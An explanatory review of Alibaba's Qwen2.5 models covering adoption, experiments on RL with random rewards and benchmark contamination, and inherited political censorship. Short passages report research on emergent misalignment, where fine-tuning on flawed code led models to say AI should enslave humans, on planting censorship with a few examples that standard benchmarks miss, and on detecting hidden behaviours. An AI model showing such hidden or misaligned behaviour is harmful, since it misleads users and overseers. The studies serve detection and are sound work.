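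The ranking is different on one of those measures, usage through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models hosted by many companies. Among the open models OpenRouter reported for January 2026, DeepSeek's handled 31.1% of the tokens and those of the phone maker Xiaomi handled 27.2%. Qwen's lead is in small models that people download and adapt, while large models do much of the work that developers buy as a service.

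Download totals for the Qwen family vary even more than derivative counts. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its models had over 3 billion downloads in six months, while Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion for the year to August. Lambert and Brand counted only 942 million from November 2023 to March 2026, because they tracked a selected list of language models and removed suspicious spikes from the older data. Qwen ranks first in all three counts.

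Most uploaded models also get very little use. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, 85.6% of public models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% account for 99.2% of downloads. A high derivative count therefore shows that many people experiment with Qwen, but it is much weaker evidence of how many products depend on it.

### Why developers chose Qwen

The usual explanations are the range of sizes, the permissive licences and the models' ability in mathematics and code.

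The best-supported explanation for Qwen's popularity is its range of model sizes. Models below 10B parameters make up about three-quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked, and Qwen accounts for 44% of those downloads. Qwen also offered 14B and 32B models, sizes that Llama 3 lacked. Automated downloads inflate the figures for small models, including Llama's.

The licence seems to have mattered less to people who only download a model. The 3B had more than twice as many downloads as Llama's 3B, despite its research-only licence. The licence may matter more to companies that publish derivatives. DeepSeek started all four of its Qwen distillations from Apache-licensed models, and switched to Llama for a 70B. Nvidia used the same four sizes of Qwen2.5 for OpenReasoning-Nemotron, a set of reasoning models it published in 2025. But Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, used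 the 72B despite its special licence, combining it with an image encoder to make InternVL3-78B. That model had 6.3 million downloads by May 2026, almost as many as the 72B Instruct model.

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct beat Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on all fourteen of Alibaba's launch tests but has less than a third as many downloads. The Llama model came out two months earlier, which may have given it a lasting advantage. Alibaba's steady releases probably helped Qwen later. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* attributes the family's influence to frequent updates across many sizes and tasks, not to any single version.

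Ability in mathematics was more important to researchers. Qwen2.5 became the standard model for experiments on RL with verifiable rewards.

### A common model for experiments

Open-weight models are also useful for studying safety, because researchers can retrain them and examine the result. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and other models on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The models then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the Qwen model.

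Many teams studying reasoning tested their methods only on Qwen. This matters because models of similar size can respond differently to the same training, as an early comparison showed. Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B the same RL training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 2, 5, 7 and 10 can make 40 as 7 × 5 + 10 ÷ 2. Both models did poorly at first. Around step 30 of training, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60% correct, compared with 30% for Llama.

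Gandhi and colleagues traced the difference to behaviors that Qwen already showed, such as checking a result and abandoning an approach that fails. After they fine-tuned Llama on examples of these behaviors, RL improved it as much as it improved Qwen, even when the examples ended in wrong answers. This is strong evidence that a model's behavior before RL affects how much it gains from RL, at least for 3B models on one kind of puzzle.

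### Improvement from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, replacing the reward for correct answers with progressively worse ones. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
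| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing: each answer had a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding wrong answers helped because many of them were close to the right ones, so the reward still favoured mostly sound reasoning. Random rewards carry no such information, yet they produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards.

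Other model families behaved differently. OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse with random ones. The effect was also smaller on newer problems. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, held after the training data for these models ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

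Shao and colleagues found that a safeguard called clipping keeps the effects of random rewards from canceling out in GRPO. Without clipping they should cancel, because GRPO subtracts the group average, so random rewards push the model up and down equally. Clipping limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability. Let $r$ be the new probability divided by the old one. GRPO ignores further upward pushes once $r$ rises above $1+\epsilon$ and further downward pushes once $r$ falls below $1-\epsilon$.

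Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example with $\epsilon = 0.2$. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. Past either limit, the remaining pushes bring it back, so it stays roughly where it was. A token with a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so only the lower limit has any effect, and the net push is upward. Random rewards therefore raise the probability of tokens that were already very likely.

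Shao and colleagues tested this by removing the clipping in three ways. None of these runs reproduced the steady improvement in 650 steps, although performance sometimes rose or fell by chance in repeated runs without clipping.

### Existing habits or memorised answers

Clipping may have raised the score by strengthening an existing preference, and Shao and colleagues proposed that this preference was a habit they call code reasoning. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 answers and made up the output, since it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28.0% of those without code. (Shao and colleagues also give 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.) After training with random rewards, it used code in 95.6% of answers.

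Shao and colleagues then changed the coding habit directly. Making the mathematics model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. It also lowered the general Qwen2.5-7B's score from 41.6% to 22.2%, because that model writes code often but badly. Most of that model's gain from RL came from giving up the habit. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from answers containing Python, rewarding boxed answers no longer helped the mathematics model. Rewarding wrong answers still raised its MATH-500 score as much as before, so code is only part of the explanation.

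Wu and colleagues proposed that the model had memorised the test. They gave it only the first 60% of each problem and checked whether it could reproduce the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC, an American school contest | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
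| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In one case, Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the original question with "2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power" and gave the correct answer, 7. Across MATH-500, the mathematics model answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly, while Llama answered 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, they answered 2.0% and 1.0%, respectively.

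These results are hard to explain without contamination. Alibaba's overlap filter should have removed exact copies of all but the shortest problems, so some copies evidently got past it. Alibaba's published MATH scores for Qwen2.5 probably overstate the models' ability. The AIME 2024 scores of models built on it should also be treated with some caution, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 6 of the 30 problems. But the models can do mathematics they have not memorised. Wu and colleagues also say they do well on LiveMathBench and AIME 2025 when given the whole problem.

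To find out whether memory explained the gains from random rewards, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, such as long chains of fractions, squares and cubes. They used 700 problems of each length for training and 300 for testing. Exact answers were so rare that they gave partial credit for closeness. With $a$ for the model's answer and $b$ for the correct one, the reward was

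$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is now just a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 100.5 instead of 100 earns about 0.75. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily, until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems that faded on the 10-step ones, and rewarding bad answers made performance collapse.

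Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500, but their experiment does not quite establish this. The new problems, unlike those in MATH-500, are long calculations in which the model typically gives many tokens a probability of only about 0.5. According to Wu and colleagues' own account of clipping, random rewards have little effect on such tokens, whether or not the problem was in the training data. A better test would use new problems that are as easy for the model as those in MATH-500.

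The two explanations also overlap. In both, clipping strengthens what the model already tends to do. Some of the apparently memorised solutions contain Python, so the model's habit of writing code may partly come from them. Shao and colleagues' best evidence against memorisation alone is that the model stays accurate when they change the numbers in a familiar problem. But it stops using code when they retell the problem as a different story.

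Part of the gain may not come from better reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that the base models score much lower when the question is wrapped in Alibaba's chat format, which base models have not learned to use. RL then teaches the format and recovers points that the model could have scored from the start. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team found that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without training, almost as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar objection to several RL papers on Qwen, arguing that a method presented as improving reasoning should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt.

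Later work casts doubt on contamination as a complete explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the problems it used for RL do not appear among the sources Alibaba listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but the model could still have memorised the test problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In its experiments on OLMo 2, the questions were strings of random tokens and the rewards were also random, so there were no problems to remember. The results still differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the tokens. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The prompt and the starting model can therefore determine the effect of random rewards even when memorised questions play no part.

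*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, considers the question still open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. It lists a third explanation, that strong models of any family gain from random rewards, and cites gains on models other than Qwen. Probably a low starting score, a useful habit and memorised problems all left Qwen2.5-Math-7B with points on MATH-500 that almost any training could recover.

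Whichever explanation is right, an improvement with Qwen2.5 on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a training method works. Shao and colleagues repeated two published methods on a range of models. One rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer, and the other trains on a single problem. Both consistently improved Qwen models, but with few exceptions they didn't improve Llama or OLMo.

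## Political censorship in Qwen2.5 and in models built on it

Models built on Qwen2.5 start with whatever political restrictions Alibaba trained into it. On subjects that China censors, the models sometimes give the Chinese government's position or refuse to answer. How often they do so depends heavily on the test. Models that DeepSeek made from Qwen2.5 refused well under 1% of prompts in one study and up to 44% in another.

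### Refusal, omission, official wording and false statements

Refusal is the easiest form of censorship to recognise. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-32B refuses a politically sensitive request about China but complies with one about France.

A model can also answer a question but leave out the main point. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that a Chinese model, when asked about internet censorship, answered that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" but did not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites.

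Answers about Taiwan often use Beijing's official wording. When asked in Chinese who the president of Taiwan was, a Japanese company's fine-tuned version of Qwen replied that Taiwan had always been an inseparable part of China. It named Tsai Ing-wen but added that the correct title was "regional leader". 伊藤 and 高口 (2025) report this example in *日本向けにファインチューニングされた中国系大規模言語モデルに北京の検閲は残るか？*, a study of whether Beijing's censorship survives in Chinese models adapted for Japan.

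False statements are the hardest to interpret, because all language models make mistakes. In Pan and Xu's study, one Chinese model's answer identified Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. But between 6% and 10% of the answers from non-Chinese models were also completely inaccurate, so a single error is weak evidence of censorship. Pan and Xu did not test Qwen.

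Qwen2.5 answers some sensitive questions. In a forum post from November 2024, *Qwen2.5-coder on the events occurring during the Tiananmen Square protests*, the programming model gives an account of the 1989 protests that includes dates and mentions the government's crackdown.

### The Chinese rules

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image, among other things. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to the research institute CEIAS.

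Officials also ask the models questions. 伊藤 and 高口 cite press reports about a developer that failed its first inspection without learning why. It had to guess what the officials wanted, and passed after several months of changes.

Under a 2024 technical standard, providers should prepare at least 500 questions that a service should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The service should refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The second group includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its model avoid politics altogether. This gives the company a reason to train the model to give official answers as well as to refuse.

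The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A German company that downloads Qwen2.5 and runs it for German customers has no duties under them. But Alibaba offers Qwen in China, and any political training it gave the models to satisfy the regulator is still in the weights that people download abroad.

### Tests of Qwen2.5

Yadav and colleagues gave seven models 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. They based half on censored tweets from five countries and made the other half by adapting prompts about China to six countries. Qwen2.5-32B completely refused 38.7% of the prompts, almost the same as GPT-4o's 37.4%. Llama 3.1 8B refused 63.1%.

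Many of these prompts ask for something harmful as well as political, so a refusal may have nothing to do with censorship. Yadav and colleagues therefore extracted the topic of each prompt and asked only whether the model could answer questions about it. Qwen2.5-32B refused 4.8% of these neutral versions and GPT-4o refused 7.0%. On this evidence, Qwen2.5 is not unusually reluctant to discuss politics in general. But most of the prompts concern other countries, so the totals reveal little about how it handles questions about China.

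For *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Noels, Bied and colleagues asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Qwen2.5-72B refused more often for people born in China than for people born elsewhere. This finding is limited because the sample had only 57 people born in China, and some apparent refusals were statements that the model did not know the person. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused more often overall than Qwen, and most often for people from the United States and other developed countries.

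Qwen2.5 differs most clearly from a Western model on Taiwan. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about the island's government and status, in Traditional Chinese and in English. Qwen2.5-72B gave passing answers to three in Chinese and two in English, while Llama 3.3 70B passed nine in each language.

Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and the test measures agreement with Taiwan's position. An answer failed if it contained phrases such as "One China principle", even if it only reported that Beijing uses them. In a later paper, Ko found that such keyword rules often failed answers for attributing a claim to Beijing or denying it. The exact scores are therefore unreliable, but the same rules applied to Llama, and they are unlikely to explain a gap of six or seven questions out of ten.

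None of these studies tested QwQ. Pan and Xu's refusal rates do not apply to Qwen, because they come from other models. Four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of their 145 questions about Chinese politics when asked in Chinese, and five non-Chinese models refused less than 3%.

### Training data or post-training

Alibaba could have introduced this behaviour deliberately in post-training, or the models could have learned it in pre-training from Chinese text already subject to state censorship. The evidence suggests that most of the refusals came from post-training and that the official wording came from both stages.

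In the test by Noels and colleagues, Qwen2.5 refused most often in Arabic rather than Chinese, which suggests that censored Chinese text was not the main cause of the refusals. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and non-Chinese models. The gap between the two groups of models narrowed on less sensitive subjects, which suggests that the Chinese models did not refuse more simply because they were less capable. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

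Another way to find the source is to compare the base and Instruct versions. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) did this in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* by comparing activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They trained one model to reproduce another's activations on ordinary requests, then looked for subjects on which the two still differed. The base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5 differed on subjects sensitive in China, while a pair of Llama 2 models did not. This points to post-training, although the comparison doesn't measure how often the models' answers differ.

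The two stages are also not fully separate, because Alibaba used Qwen2 Instruct models to help prepare Qwen2.5's pre-training text. Those models had political restrictions, which a user called leonardlin explored on Hugging Face, and some of their behavior may have passed into Qwen2.5's base models through that text.

Training data can affect political answers, even in Western models. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) found evidence of bias from censored text in every model it tested. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026), Ko tested Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a model from the American company Nvidia, with the statement that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. The model gave "yes" a 91% probability when the statement was in the Simplified characters used on the mainland, and 6% when it was in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan.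 Ko also examined 740,000 Chinese web documents and found that texts about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often in Simplified characters as in Traditional. The web text is a plausible cause of the difference in answers, but Nvidia also post-trained the model on data generated by Chinese models.

A company that hosts a model can add a separate filter that blocks questions or answers without changing the weights. Noels and colleagues looked for signs of such filters, such as error messages and identical stock replies. They found them for DeepSeek and Gemini, among others, but all of Qwen2.5-72B's refusals appeared to come from the model itself. Alibaba's own service may behave differently. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that the same Chinese model could refuse a question through one provider and answer it through another. In that study,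 the DeepSeek models refused five questions about a liquor company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping.

### What the R1 distillations inherited

The R1 distillations started from base models, so they never went through Alibaba's post-training for the Instruct versions. Any censorship in them must come from pre-training or from DeepSeek's training examples. Two studies measured this censorship and got very different results.

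*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that the full R1 censored but three Western models did not flag as unsafe. *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) used 1,455 prompts that others had compiled as sensitive in China, and 513 harmful requests for comparison. The table gives the percentage of each set that the models refused. For *R1dacted*, the percentage also includes stock official replies.

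| R1 distillation | Naseh: sensitive prompts | Cyberey and Evans: sensitive prompts | Cyberey and Evans: harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.26 | 25.0 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.29 | 32.4 | 23.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.29 | – | – |
| Qwen 32B | 0.30 | 43.6 | 25.7 |
| Llama 8B | 0.25 | – | – |
| Llama 70B | 0.15 | – | – |

Part of the discrepancy comes from the choice of prompts. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini also refused about 83% of the prompts in one of the two collections that Cyberey and Evans used, because many of them were unsafe. The other collection consists of questions that Qwen2-7B-Instruct had refused. Unsafe prompts are only part of the explanation, though, because the distillations refused the politically sensitive prompts more often than the plainly harmful ones.

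The prompt format may matter more. In Cyberey and Evans's test, the models skipped their usual reasoning on 60% to 75% of sensitive prompts. They then either refused or answered directly, often with something close to the government's position. Naseh and colleagues almost never saw this. Cyberey and Evans did not use the format DeepSeek recommends, which makes the models reason before they answer. If Naseh and colleagues did, that could explain much of the difference.

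Naseh and colleagues found that the Qwen and Llama distillations refused similar numbers of prompts. The largest difference, between the 32B Qwen and 70B Llama models, was about 15 prompts in 10,030. Most of the refusals concerned Tiananmen. Because Llama is an American model, the refusals more likely came from a few censored examples in DeepSeek's data than from Qwen. Yadav and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, since the 70B Llama distillation refused 11.8% of their neutral questions, compared with 0.9% for the Llama 3.3 model of the same size.

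Naseh and colleagues then tested how few censored examples are needed to make a model censor its answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples plus up to 30 censored answers about Taiwan. With 30, the model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With 10, it censored 82%. The censorship also spread to other political subjects, but scores on mathematics and science tests stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only the usual benchmarks would not have noticed it.

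### What further training removes

Fine-tuning for another purpose can remove much of the censorship. 伊藤 and 高口 asked four Japanese models built on Qwen, some of them on Qwen2.5, 50 sensitive questions in Simplified Chinese, three times each. Three of the models never evaded a question and the fourth evaded 14%, for an average of 3.5%. Eight Chinese models in the researchers' earlier study averaged 15.2%. 伊藤 and 高口 could not tell whether the developers had removed the refusals deliberately or the Japanese training text had displaced them.

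One of the models still refused to respond to "六四" (6/4, the date of the Tiananmen killings). The model that gave the official answer about Taiwan's "regional leader" had an evasion rate of zero, because the researchers' word list recognised only refusals and disclaimers. A model can therefore have a low refusal rate and still use official wording.

Deliberate attempts to remove the censorship have had similar results, though the best-documented ones involve other models. The American company Perplexity retrained the full R1 with 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics, and the new version did not censor any of Naseh and colleagues' 10,030 prompts. But when the researchers got the original R1 to answer the same prompts, GPT-4.1 rated its answer more accurate than the new version's 58% of the time. Ko tested a version of Qwen3.8 that someone had edited to remove refusals. It no longer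 refused questions about 1989, but it still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. Adding four sentences of instructions before each question brought its answers close to Taiwan's position.

### Hidden influence and open weights

Pan and Xu worry that companies outside China could unknowingly spread censorship by building on Chinese models. Omissions and official wording are a greater danger than refusals, because a user new to a subject can tell when a model refuses to answer but not when it leaves out a fact.

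The usual reply is that anyone can inspect and retrain an open-weight model, unlike a closed one. Research on Qwen gives this some support. Haselhorst and colleagues planted hidden behaviours in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, such as quoting Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, and their method ranked the relevant subjects near the top without any information about what to look for. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature inside Qwen3 associated with Chinese government positions and tests how it affects the model's answers.

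Openness helps only if someone does this work, and few developers who fine-tune a small model will. How much the bias matters depends on the use. A bias about Taiwan is unlikely to affect a model that solves equations or completes code, but for news and education, 伊藤 and 高口 recommend a fuller assessment, including tests in the users' language.
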